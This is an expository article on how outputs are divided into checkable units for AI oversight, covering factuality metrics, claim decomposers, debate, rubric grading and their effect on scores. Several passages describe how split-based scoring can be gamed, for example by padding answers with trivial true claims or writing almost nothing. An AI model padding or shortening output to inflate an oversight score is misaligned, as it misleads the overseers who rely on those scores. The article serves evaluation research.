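# How the way outputs are split into checkable units shapes oversight verdicts

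## How an output becomes a set of units and then a verdict

Overseeing an AI system involves checking its outputs, for example whether a biography is accurate, a proof is valid, or medical advice is safe. The overseer may be a person or another model. Overseers often divide a long output into small pieces, check each piece separately, and combine the results into a score or a pass-or-fail decision. A piece that receives its own verdict is a *unit*, and the division into units is the *split*. An overseer can split the same text in many ways, and the choice can change the final verdict.

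### Why overseers split outputs

Long texts are rarely all true or all false. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found an average of 4.4 separate pieces of information per sentence in ChatGPT biographies. In 40% of the sentences, Wikipedia supported some of the pieces but not others. A single true-or-false verdict on such a sentence is wrong about part of it. A middle label such as "partly supported" does not help much, because annotators may disagree about what it covers.

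Splitting also makes a judgment easier to audit. If one reader gives a ten-page summary 70 out of 100 for faithfulness and another gives it 50, they can't tell from the scores where they differ. If both have marked every clause, they can compare their marks and find the clauses they disagree on. Annotators also tend to agree more on small units. In the studies behind *LongEval* (2023), a set of guidelines for human evaluation of long summaries, moving to finer units such as clauses cut the standard deviation between annotators' scores from 18.5 to 6.8. However, annotators can still agree on a wrong verdict.

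The remaining reason is that a weak judge who cannot answer a question may be able to answer the smaller questions it breaks down into. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives a mathematical example. Alice states how many prime numbers lie below some huge number, which is too many for the judge to count. She must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half is wrong too, and her opponent Bob points to that half. Alice then divides that half, and they repeat the process until they disagree about a single number. For a range of a million numbers this takes about twenty rounds, and the judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that one number is prime.

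### The five stages

Fact-checking researchers call the usual procedure *decompose-then-verify*. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, divide it into decomposition, retrieval, verification and aggregation. It helps to treat retrieval as part of verification, and to give a place of their own to two jobs that many systems fold into the decomposition prompt. That makes five stages:

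1. Split. A *decomposer*, which may be a model, a person or a fixed rule, divides the output into units.
2. Select. The overseer decides which units go forward. Opinions and instructions usually drop out here, and some systems also cap the number of units.
3. Restore context. A rewriting step turns "she shared it with him" into a statement that a stranger could check. The technical name is *decontextualization*.
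4. Verify. A *verifier*, again a model or a person, judges each unit, usually against evidence from a search.
5. Aggregate. A rule turns the unit verdicts into one verdict or score.

Selection can come before splitting. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a claim extractor called Claimify, in which a model first discards sentences with nothing verifiable in them, then uses the surrounding text to resolve ambiguous wording, and then writes out separate claims. If the surrounding text doesn't resolve an ambiguity, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear.

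These early stages can substantially change what a verifier checks. Hu and colleagues show how two published decomposers split the same three sentences about the Sukhoi Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft. One, designed to extract the smallest possible facts, returned eight claims. These included "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which a verifier can hardly check without knowing what "its" refers to or what the factor affects. The other, designed to extract only verifiable claims, returned five, none of them from the last sentence, which was about what the aircraft's success would depend on.

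OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied that model, describes factuality tests that use a version of this process in industry. OpenAI's o3 model lists every factual claim in a response that is relevant to the prompt, so splitting and selection happen in one step. Another instance of o3 then receives the claims in batches of ten, searches the web, and marks each one true, false or unsure. This verifier also sees the original prompt and response, so the claims do not have to make sense on their own.

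OpenAI's figures also rank two models in opposite orders depending on whether errors are aggregated by claim or by response. For ordinary ChatGPT traffic, its chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* plots the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with at least one major error. By claims, o3 did slightly better than the older GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%), but by responses it did slightly worse (22.0% against 20.6%). I would not read much into either ranking, because the gaps are small and the claim figure includes minor errors while the response figure does not.

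*EAVer* (2026) still describes a fixed sequence of decomposing, searching and verifying as common practice. Its main criticism is that this sequence is inefficient, because the number of searches grows with the number of claims and related claims repeatedly trigger the same search. EAVer therefore trains a verifier to group related claims and reuse the evidence.

### What the unit is, and who makes it

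Researchers developed this pipeline for *factuality scoring*, which measures how much of a text is true. The unit is a claim, and the decomposer is usually a prompted language model. The verifier compares each claim with a source such as Wikipedia or web search results.

In *process supervision* the output is a chain of reasoning, typically the solution to a mathematics problem, and the unit is a step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained the model that writes the solutions to put each step on a new line, so the same model writes the reasoning and splits it. People labelled the steps, and these labels were used to train a *process reward model* (PRM), which scores every step of a new solution and can locate the first mistake. Human labels are expensive, and *LeanPRM* (2026) describes the main substitute, which is to have a model continue from a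 given step many times and check how the continuations turn out.

*Debate* sets two AI systems against each other before a less capable judge. The debaters split the output as they argue, and the unit is the sub-claim they end up contesting. The judge follows one of a vast number of possible lines of argument. Irving and colleagues hope that, with strong debaters on both sides, this line is good evidence about all the lines that nobody pursued.

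*Rubric grading* splits the standard into units and leaves the output whole. Each unit is a *criterion*, one requirement that the response either meets or does not. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the criteria for HealthBench, an OpenAI test built on 5,000 health conversations. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, and that a grading model gives a separate yes or no on each before the points are added up.

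### FActScore and factual precision

The common form of factuality scoring goes back to FActScore. Others had already broken texts into small facts to check them, but Min and colleagues turned the practice into a standard measure for long model-written text. Their unit is the *atomic fact*, a short statement with one piece of information in it. *Factual precision* is the share of a text's atomic facts that a chosen knowledge source supports. For a response *y* with atomic facts *A*<sub>*y*</sub> and a knowledge source *C*:

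$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the source supports the fact and 0 if it does not, so *f(y)* is the proportion of facts that the source supports. A model's FActScore is the average of this proportion over the prompts it answers, excluding refusals.

The formula assumes that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions. Even there, pairs of annotators checking the same facts disagreed on 4% to 12% of them, depending on which system had written the biography.

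Min and colleagues picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages and asked three systems (InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based PerplexityAI) for a biography of each. InstructGPT then broke every sentence into atomic facts, and human annotators revised the results, splitting facts further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. The annotators' divisions therefore did not fully match the model's, and later work has not settled what counts as one piece of information.

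Other annotators labelled each fact supported, not supported or irrelevant. Most irrelevant facts depend on an earlier false one. For example, if an output wrongly says that an actress appeared in a show, the fact that the show exists is irrelevant. The published percentages work out only if irrelevant facts stay in the denominator, where they lower the score as much as false ones do.

InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. Each biography contained 26 to 41 facts on average and cost about $4 to check by hand, so Min and colleagues also automated the procedure. In the automated version, nobody revises InstructGPT's split. A retriever pulls passages from the person's Wikipedia page, and a language model labels each fact "true" or "false". The best variant for each system came within two percentage points of the human score, but these scores are averages, in which facts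 the verifier wrongly accepts can offset facts it wrongly rejects.

Factual precision also does not measure omissions, so a model that writes three safe sentences can outscore one that attempts a full biography. Min and colleagues knew this and recommended reporting the refusal rate and the average number of facts with the score.

### One sentence, three splits

The sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won the 1904 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel" contains one mistake, the year of the prize. The Nobel Prize organisation's biographical page, *Marie Curie*, confirms the place and year of birth. Its page *Nobel Prize in Physics 1903* confirms the three laureates and gives the correct year, 1903.

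| Split | Units supported | Factual precision | Verdict if every unit must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 0 of 1 | 0% | Fail |
| Two claims, one on the birth and one on the prize | 1 of 2 | 50% | Fail |
| Six atomic facts | 5 of 6 | 83% | Fail |

The six facts are that she was born in Warsaw, that she was born in 1867, that she won a Nobel Prize in Physics, that she won it in 1904, that Pierre Curie shared it, and that Henri Becquerel shared it. No verifier has made a mistake anywhere in the table. The sentence and the evidence stay the same, and factual precision still runs from 0% to 83%. The rule that every unit must pass is indifferent to the split here, because one false unit is enough to fail. (Other aggregation rules fall somewhere in between.)

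The score can also change when the number of units stays the same. Suppose the decomposer had included the date in the units about Pierre Curie and Becquerel, writing that each shared the *1904* prize. The wrong year would then make three of the six units false, and the same sentence would score 3 of 6.

### Changed scores, wrong verdicts and gamed verdicts

Three questions are easy to confuse here, so the Curie sentence alone is not enough to conclude that splitting distorts oversight.

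The split can change the score for factual precision, but a changed score is not necessarily wrong. Someone who wants to know how much of the sentence is right learns more from 5 of 6 than from 0 of 1, while an editor deciding whether to print it as it stands needs to know that it fails.

Testing whether splitting makes verdicts less accurate requires an independent reference, such as a trusted label for the whole text, and a comparison of verdicts with and without splitting. Hu and colleagues ran such comparisons and found that splitting generally helped weaker verifiers and tended to hurt stronger ones. The effect therefore varies between overseers, which could not have been established from the Curie sentence alone.

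A model could raise its score by exploiting how its output is split, which matters once developers use the scores to train models or to choose between them. Adding that Warsaw is a city and that physics is a science raises the Curie score from 5 of 6 to 7 of 8 without changing the date. Rubrics have a similar weakness. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that longer answers have more opportunities to satisfy positive criteria, so OpenAI adjusts its HealthBench scores for length. These examples show that padding can raise a score, but training experiments are needed to find out whether models learn to pad.

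## How small a unit should be

Min and colleagues do not define what counts as one piece of information in an atomic fact, so in practice it depends on the worked examples in the decomposer's prompt. Later researchers have tried to define it more exactly, because factual precision is calculated by counting these pieces and because verifiers are sensitive to how much information a claim contains.

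### Competing definitions

*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) defines an atomic claim as an indivisible minimal fact that describes either a property of an individual or a relationship between individuals. An indivisible claim cannot be split into simpler claims without losing meaning. The claim must also be unambiguous, worth verifying, and possible to judge without the surrounding text.

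Annotators used this definition to split 500 Chinese answers into 4,956 claims, and the researchers then tested whether language models would produce the same claims. Given only the definition, the best of seven models scored 8% on exact matches (an F1 score, which penalises both missing and surplus claims). Llama 3 8B scored close to zero with the definition, 21% with three worked examples and 41% after training on 350 annotated answers. Exact matching is a strict test and these are old, small models. Still, the examples did far more than the definition to make the models' claims match the annotators' claims.

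The phrase about properties and relationships comes from the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who held that all other facts are composed of such atomic facts. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, combine Russell's idea with *neo-Davidsonian* semantics, a linguistic theory that treats events as individuals too. Here, "Curie won the prize in 1903" describes an event of winning and splits into separate claims about it: Curie was the winner, the prize was the thing won, and the year was 1903. Each claim involves one or two individuals, so the units are very small.

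Units this small can misstate the original text. The prompts in *CLATTER* (2025), which describes a method for detecting unsupported claims, include a Davidsonian-style split of the caption "A blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors". One of the five units is "the doors are paint". Under the prompts' rule, a single unsupported unit is enough to reject the whole claim, so a verifier that reads this unit literally could reject a true caption because of something its writer never asserted.

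A more rigid format is the *triple*, which has a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024), in *RefChecker*, chose triples because short free-form sentences have no clear boundaries and often overlap. They compared four unit sizes on 2,100 responses, using seven verifiers and judging each response by its worst unit. Sentences scored 5 F1 points higher than whole responses, and short free-form claims scored 3.5 points lower than sentences. Triples scored highest, 10 points above whole responses. Human annotators had labelled these responses triple by triple, which may have favoured triples.

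Some assertions do not survive any of this. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, give the example of a claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. Its point lies in the connection between its parts. Song and colleagues therefore extract *verifiable claims*, each of which describes a single event or state with all the modifiers needed to identify it. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." stays whole, and it passes only if the evidence supports the founding, the year and the place. (Their system, VeriScore, also skips content that nobody could verify.)

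They also found that very fine splits can count the same information several times. SAFE, an earlier fact-checking system that reuses FActScore's splitting prompt, turned one description of Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If it were not a Napoleonic museum, that one mistake would make three of the four claims false.

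### Whether splitting has an endpoint

Metropolitansky and Larson argue that the pursuit of atomicity "lacks a clear endpoint". Their example is "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which divides naturally into one claim for each state. A decomposer could also correctly infer from the sentence that at least one state has such a ban, that California has implemented a ban of some kind, and that "California exists". They add that earlier work did not find a consistent benefit from greater atomicity, and they leave atomicity out of their criteria for judging claim extractors.

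One reply is that a decomposer only needs a practical rule for when to stop splitting, and several prompts contain one. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), which evaluates AI systems that research and write reports, has a rule to split only "truly parallel elements". The rule works well on the plastic bag sentence. The two states are parallel, so they are split, and neither resulting claim has any parallel elements left to split.

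Zhang and colleagues' rule, to stop when a further split would lose meaning, works less well. "California implemented a ban" omits what was banned, but a decomposer can add that in another unit, "the ban covered plastic bags". Together the two units preserve the meaning, so the rule arguably allows the split. Wanner and colleagues rule out "California exists" by not counting existence as a property, but this still allows "California implemented a ban".

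*PACE* (2026), which deals with hidden conflicts in users' requests, defines an atomic fact as one item worth storing in a knowledge base. Details of the same real-world assertion stay together if separating them would leave weak or incomplete items. This definition takes some judgment to apply, but it gives a good reason to exclude "California exists", since nobody would need to store it.

A stopping rule can therefore end the regress, but sensible rules stop at different points. The Marie Curie sentence with the wrong prize year scored 5 of 6 when split into six facts. If a decomposer separates only parallel elements, the place and year of birth stay together in one true claim. The prize then forms one false claim, for a score of 1 of 2, or two false claims if the decomposer separates the two men who shared it, for a score of 1 of 3.

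*MedSNIP* (2026), a benchmark for checking medical statements, uses different rules for different kinds of text. In answers for consumers, a sentence listing three side effects becomes three units. In clinical vignettes, which are short case descriptions, a sentence is normally one unit and a chain of causes stays whole. This seems to me a sensible way to check medical text, because a list contains separate facts while a diagnostic argument depends on the links between its steps. However, a score of 80% on one kind of text is not directly comparable to 80% on the other.

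### How the decomposer changes the score

Wanner and colleagues measured how the choice of decomposer affects scores, using texts that Min and colleagues had already collected. They split 500 biographies from each of 12 language models with each of six decomposers, and scored all the results with the same FActScore verifier. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are now of historical interest, but the differences between decomposers still matter.

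| Decomposer | Units per biography | Units that the original sentence supports | FActScore | DecompScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with Russellian and neo-Davidsonian examples | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0% | 42.3 |
| FActScore's examples with a reworded instruction | 32.9 | 97.2% | 34.9% | 32.1 |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3% | 31.7 |
| PredPatt, which uses a grammatical parse | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% | 29.2 |
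| Prompt that includes a grammatical parse | 28.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% | 27.1 |
| Prompt from WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia claims | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0% | 20.0 |

The same biographies score from 24.1% to 35.3%, depending on which of six decomposers splits them into units. Most of that range comes from PredPatt, which produced units such as "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights. The other five decomposers lie within 2.3 points of each other. The finest and coarsest splits have the same average score, 33.0%, although the finest has more than twice as many units.

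Individual models' scores differed more than that agreement suggests. Switching from the WiCE prompt to the Russellian one lowered GPT-4's score from 54.8% to 51.1% and raised that of Alpaca 13B, a small open model, from 35.1% to 38.9%. The choice of decomposer also affected rankings. GPT-4 ranked first with every decomposer except PredPatt, with which it ranked third, behind ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B.

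Some of the errors belonged to the decomposers. When Wanner and colleagues discarded units that the original sentence did not support, average scores rose by between 2.6 and 4.2 points. FActScore had been blaming the writer for claims that the decomposer invented. (The texts also included some refusals to answer, so part of the rise may come from discarding units made out of those.)

Wanner and colleagues introduced *DecompScore* to compare decomposers directly. A language model checks each unit against the sentence it came from, and DecompScore is the average number of supported units per biography. Because it is a count rather than a percentage, a decomposer scores higher by producing more supported units. Wanner and colleagues prefer the decomposer with the highest score, especially when a reading of its output also shows good coverage and fine splitting.

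I think the number of units is a weak guide without reading the units themselves. Wanner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the right number for a passage, so a higher count may mean better coverage or just finer splitting. PredPatt scores 29.2 against the WiCE prompt's 20.0, even though one in seven of its units misrepresents the source. Repetition also raises the count, since all four Longwood House claims would earn credit, as would "California exists". A decomposer could also skip half a text and still reach the same count by splitting the other half very finely.

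*DecMetrics* (2025) uses three separate measures for these qualities. Completeness measures whether the units include everything in the original, correctness measures whether the original supports them, and "semantic entropy" measures whether they are distinct from one another. The Longwood House split would do poorly on semantic entropy. None of these measures shows which unit size a verifier handles best.

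### Fitting the unit to the verifier

Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, look for the size that suits a particular verifier. They measure a claim by the number *n* of nontrivial facts in it:

$$\text{atomicity} = \log_2 n$$

A claim with one fact is at level 0, with two facts at level 1, and with four facts at level 2. The term "atomicity" is confusing here, because a higher level means a coarser claim. Level −1 is for partly empty fragments, such as "String exists", taken from a statement that *The String* is a collection of poetry. Metropolitansky and Larson's regress ends up at this level.

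The scale depends on a prior decision about what counts as one fact. Lu and colleagues put Min and colleagues' human-edited facts at level 0, merged them in pairs to build claims up to level 4, and used GPT-3.5 to split them down to level −1. Lu and colleagues place a passage about a surfer's injury and comeback at level 2, which should mean four facts, but FActScore's prompt extracts at least seven.

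They then measured each verifier's confidence, defined as the gap between the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false". When all the verifiers could retrieve evidence, confidence peaked at level 0 for Llama 3 8B, level 1 for an older 7-billion-parameter Llama, and level 2 for a 3-billion-parameter T5 model trained for this task. These models are small, so the result does not establish where a current frontier model's confidence would peak, or whether it would have a clear peak.

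Lu and colleagues use this finding to train a *policy*, a small network that decides when to stop splitting. The decomposer and the verifier themselves do not change. Training repeats the following steps:

1. The policy takes in a numerical summary of the current units and decides whether to split the next one, starting with the coarsest.
2. If it decides to split, a language model divides the unit into two parts of roughly equal content.
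3. The verifier judges the new parts, and the policy receives a reward equal to the change in confidence.
4. The process continues until the policy has decided to leave every remaining unit alone.

For a unit *c* that becomes parts *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub>, the reward is:

$$r = \frac{\text{Conf}(c_1) + \text{Conf}(c_2)}{2} - \text{Conf}(c)$$

The reward uses confidence because newly created units have no correct labels to check against. In the paper's data, confidence and accuracy correlated at 0.88.

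The main tests used Llama 3 8B as the verifier and compared the policy with four existing prompts. On claims at levels 1 and 2, the policy raised confidence by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.12, but only on claims from PerplexityAI. For ChatGPT's claims, Lu and colleagues report substantial gains in confidence and "negligible" gains in accuracy.

Their detailed results for ChatGPT are worse. On level 2 claims, the trained policy had the highest confidence and the lowest accuracy of all five methods, whether the verifier was given retrieved evidence, worked examples or neither. With retrieved evidence, its accuracy was 65%, compared with 81% to 89% for the others. A policy trained on confidence can evidently learn to raise a verifier's confidence without raising its accuracy.

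Lu and colleagues attribute this to a verifier too weak for ChatGPT's harder claims. The aggregation rule may also contribute, since they accept a claim only if all its units pass. A policy that stops splitting early gives the verifier fewer chances to reject a claim. That would help on mostly true text and hurt on text with many errors, and ChatGPT's biographies had more errors than PerplexityAI's.

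The unit that suits a verifier can be large. For two sentences about the tennis player Gabriela Sabatini, FActScore's prompt produced eight units, the WiCE prompt seven and the Russellian prompt eleven. A policy trained for Llama 3 8B as the verifier, without evidence, produced two, which were almost exactly the original sentences. Fitting the split to the verifier in this way means retraining the policy when the verifier changes, and the new scores will then count different units from the old ones.

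### TriQua: a core claim with qualifiers

Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, try to avoid choosing between small units and complete ones. Their system checks a claim together with its modifiers but scores the parts separately. It works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts each fact as a *base triple*. Details that limit or explain the relation, such as a time, place, condition or cause, become *qualifiers* attached to it. A general property of the subject or object normally becomes a fact of its own.
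2. The system joins the triple and its qualifiers into one search query and retrieves evidence.
3. A verifier judges the complete fact and, if the evidence does not support it, marks which parts are wrong.
4. Each base triple and each qualifier counts as one unit, so a fact with *m* qualifiers has *m* + 1 units. After removing duplicates, the system divides the number of supported units by the total.

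Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a text stating that France is in Europe and has a population of 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. VeriScore extracts two claims, one for the location and one for the population, including the date and the exclusion. TriQua also extracts two facts, but it splits the population fact into a base triple and two qualifiers, which makes four units.

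Suppose only the year is wrong. VeriScore rejects the whole population claim, so the text scores 1 of 2. TriQua rejects only the qualifier with the year, so the text scores 3 of 4. RefChecker produces four triples and could also reach 3 of 4, but one triple gives the population with no date or exclusion. A source that includes the overseas departments might contradict that triple even if the original sentence were correct.

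Partial credit can give a fact most of its points even when the base triple is wrong. Suppose the text had the right year and the right exclusion but a wildly wrong population. If the verifier marked only the number as wrong, TriQua could still count both qualifiers as supported. The population fact would then score 2 of 3, although a reader would have learned nothing true about the population of France.

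When context is attached to every fact, the same context can be counted more than once, and removing duplicates corrects this. For example, from a sentence about Ronaldo winning two trophies while playing for Corinthians, TriQua may extract two facts, each with the club as a qualifier. That makes four units. Counting the club only once leaves three, which matches the number of pieces of information in the sentence.

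Liu and colleagues tested the three systems on 157 ChatGPT biographies from Min and colleagues' data, running the systems with five language models. The table gives the average distance from the human factual precision score, in percentage points, and the Spearman correlation, which measures how closely each system's ranking of the biographies matches the ranking by human scores.

| Model running the system | Error: VeriScore | Error: RefChecker | Error: TriQua | Correlation: VeriScore | Correlation: RefChecker | Correlation: TriQua |
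|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | 9.0 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 0.858 | 0.879 | 0.873 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 8.7 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 0.864 | 0.881 | 0.882 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.5 | 0.863 | 0.891 | 0.878 |
| GLM-5 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 8.1 | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.889 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 8.8 | 10.1 | 7.9 | 0.869 | 0.853 | 0.895 |

TriQua has the smallest error with every model, but its lead over VeriScore is less than one percentage point. RefChecker orders the biographies better with three of the five models. With Qwen3.5 35B, it also has the higher Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. But its results are less stable, and it does worst on all these measures with GPT-OSS. Someone who only wants to rank biographies has little reason here to prefer TriQua to plain triples.

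TriQua's improvement over VeriScore seems to come from the scoring rather than the extraction. When Liu and colleagues gave each complete fact a single pass or fail, TriQua's error rose to between 9.2 and 10.1 points, higher than VeriScore's with every model. When they kept partial credit but left duplicates in, the error rose by only 0.3 to 0.6 points.

The human reference also favours scores that give partial credit, because it is the share of small facts that annotators found supported. A score built from small parts should therefore come closer to it than one built from larger claims. The experiment is good evidence that TriQua approximates FActScore's human annotation, but weaker evidence that the annotators used the right unit.

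Biographies may suit triples particularly well, because they consist largely of people, places, dates and awards. Liu and colleagues also split 200 GPT-4 answers on more abstract subjects, including psychology and virology. RefChecker extracted 5,198 facts from them and TriQua 10,032. A Qwen model judged that the source text supported 92.9% of RefChecker's facts and 98.5% of TriQua's. Few datasets have human labels for such small pieces of abstract text, so Liu and colleagues could compare factuality scores only on biographies.

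## Which claims are checked, and how many

A verifier can only judge the units it receives, so its score applies only to the parts of the output selected for checking. Selecting different parts can change the score.

### Filters before verification

FActScore's decomposer extracts everything in a text, which works well enough for biographies. Other answers mix facts with advice, opinions and invented examples. A verifier that searches for evidence of the last three will usually find none, so the writer loses points for sentences that aren't factual claims. VeriScore skips such content. In tests by Song and colleagues, it extracted about two claims per sentence from GPT-4's biographies, but 0.03 per sentence from GPT-4's short stories.

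Claimify has a similar filter. Examples from Metropolitansky and Larson show what happens to hedged, evaluative and interpretive wording:

| Content of the sentence | What remains | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Regenerative medicine "could revolutionize transplantation" | Nothing | The whole prediction |
| Travellers should walk or use public transport instead of renting a car | Nothing | The whole recommendation |
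| An explosion can spin a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second | The rotation speed | "Mind blowing" |
| Human activities threaten some organisms, which may not survive without conservation | The threats | The warning about survival |
| Islamic calligraphy developed various styles, reflecting the creativity of a civilization | The development of styles | The interpretation |

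Most of these losses are harmless, but a sentence's wording does not reliably indicate whether there is evidence for or against it. "This vaccine may cause infertility" is hedged, yet medical studies directly address it. "Double the dose if the pain continues" is advice, and it could be the most dangerous sentence in a medical answer. A filter that discards speculation and recommendations could remove both, so a high factuality score does not mean that an answer is safe to follow.

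Splitting can also lose the connection in a causal statement. In an example from Song and colleagues, Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. The victory and the reputation can both be real even if the victory did little for the reputation, so checking them separately may leave the causal claim unchecked. If the decomposer keeps the sentence whole, the verifier needs a source that states the connection, and search results often lack one. When annotators compared 320 claims of all kinds with search results, they found 55% supported, 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. VeriScore counts inconclusive claims as unsupported, so a causal claim may count against the writer because no source states it explicitly.

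After SAFE splits a response into claims and rewrites vague references, a language model filters out claims it judges irrelevant to the question. Song and colleagues ran this check on five texts, and it removed 11% of 211 claims. They judged 58% of the removed claims to be relevant. The rest were tautologies or not really claims. In one case, someone asked how castles looked when fully furnished and whether any were especially beautiful. The answer described Castello Maniace in Italy, and the check removed its construction dates.

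Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, left the relevance check out of their system, partly because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in the responses they studied. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found many such statements when they compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with five versions of it, each trained by a published method for improving factuality. The models that answered at length put true but irrelevant claims in 178 to 223 of their 490 biographies. Asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, one model wrote that it had no information about him and then explained that garden designers consider the climate and the soil.

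A relevance filter lowered the precision of these longer answers by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on more general questions. Those drops probably overstate the problem, because when two of the researchers labelled a sample of claims by hand, they found that the filter was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. Together with the result from Song and colleagues, this suggests that about half of the claims a relevance filter removes should have been kept.

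Other filters keep only *check-worthy* claims, meaning those important enough to justify the effort of checking. Metropolitansky and Larson list some of the criteria in use, including public interest, potential harm and relevance to a topic such as the environment. They consider check-worthiness subjective and leave it out of Claimify. (Another filter, CORE, removes trivial and repeated claims.)

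### Measuring coverage

The simplest test of how much checkable content an extractor misses is whether it finds at least one claim in every sentence that contains one. Metropolitansky and Larson use a sentence about the "iconic American flag" and its 50 stars and 13 stripes to show why this test is too lenient. One extractor might report that the flag is iconic and has numerous stars and stripes. Another might report that it has 50 stars and that it has 13 stripes. Both pass, but only the second gives the verifier any numbers to check.

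They therefore also measure coverage by *element*, which is a distinct piece of information in a sentence:

1. A language model lists the elements and labels each one verifiable or unverifiable.
2. A second prompt compares the elements with the extracted claims and decides whether the claims state, imply or omit each one.
3. The extractor is right about a verifiable element if its claims state or imply it. It is right about an unverifiable element unless its claims state it outright.

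The test used 396 answers that Microsoft Copilot wrote from web search results. Besides Claimify and VeriScore, it included SAFE's splitting and rewriting prompts and a decomposer called DnD. Neither SAFE nor DnD gives the model instructions for sentences that contain no factual claims.

| Extractor | Verifiable elements covered | Unverifiable elements left out | All elements handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
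| Claimify | 87.6% | 88.8% | 87.9% |
| DnD | 92.2% | 19.5% | 76.9% |
| SAFE | 87.4% | 26.2% | 74.6% |
| VeriScore | 56.1% | 96.9% | 64.7% |

VeriScore's filter excludes unverifiable content well, but it also loses 44% of the verifiable elements. VeriScore's precision score could still be about right if errors were equally common in the content the filter keeps and the content it loses. But an overseer looking for one particular error would have a large chance of never seeing it.

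In an earlier study, Song and colleagues had three annotators compare VeriScore's claims with those from SAFE's splitting and rewriting steps, and the annotators preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments. They may have overlooked missing claims, because unverifiable claims are easy to spot in a list, while noticing an omission requires going back to the text.

Claimify's selection stage accounts for much of its lead. Without that stage, a combined score for verifiable and unverifiable elements fell from 83.7 to 54.4. Claimify dropped only 2.4% to 5.4% of sentences as ambiguous, depending on the language model running it.

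The results depend on what counts as verifiable. Claimify and the test share a definition that excludes advice and speculation, so an extractor gets credit for dropping them. Metropolitansky and Larson restricted the element test to the 81% of sentences on which the model's labels agreed with human labels. This makes the labels more reliable but probably removes some of the harder cases.

### Why precision favours short answers

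Factual precision would still vary with length even if the extractor extracted every claim. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, precision fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. For descriptions of other subjects, such as viruses, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

Amatya and colleagues trained one model that gained precision by writing almost nothing. The training method, FAITH, cut the average length of its biographies from 274 words to 3. The model then had the highest precision of the six on biographies, 37.4% against 35.1% for the untrained model, but averaged only 0.4 supported claims per response. On general questions, its answers often contained no claims. Its precision on those questions was 10.1% if answers without claims counted as zero and 78.1% if they were excluded.

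FActScore's public code includes a length penalty that is not part of the metric's definition. By default, it multiplies the score of a text with *n* facts by *e*<sup>1−10/*n*</sup> if *n* is below ten. A text with five facts, all true, then scores 37% instead of 100%. Because the penalty ends at ten facts, it lowers the scores of one-line answers but does not distinguish a short paragraph from a full biography.

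SAFE's designers introduced a broader remedy called *F1@K*, which VeriScore also uses. It combines precision with an estimate of *recall*, the share of the expected information that a response provides. For a response with *T* claims, of which *S* are supported:

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K}$$

*K* is the number of supported claims a response needs for full recall. Supported claims beyond *K* do not increase recall. A response with no supported claims scores zero.

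Suppose a response has 40 claims and the verifier supports 30 of them. The first two rows of this table show the response's score at two values of *K*. In the last two rows, a finer decomposer splits every claim in two, and both halves receive the same verdict as the original.

| Claims | Supported | *K* | Precision | Recall | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 64 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
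| 40 | 30 | 20 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 80 | 60 | 64 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 80 | 60 | 128 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

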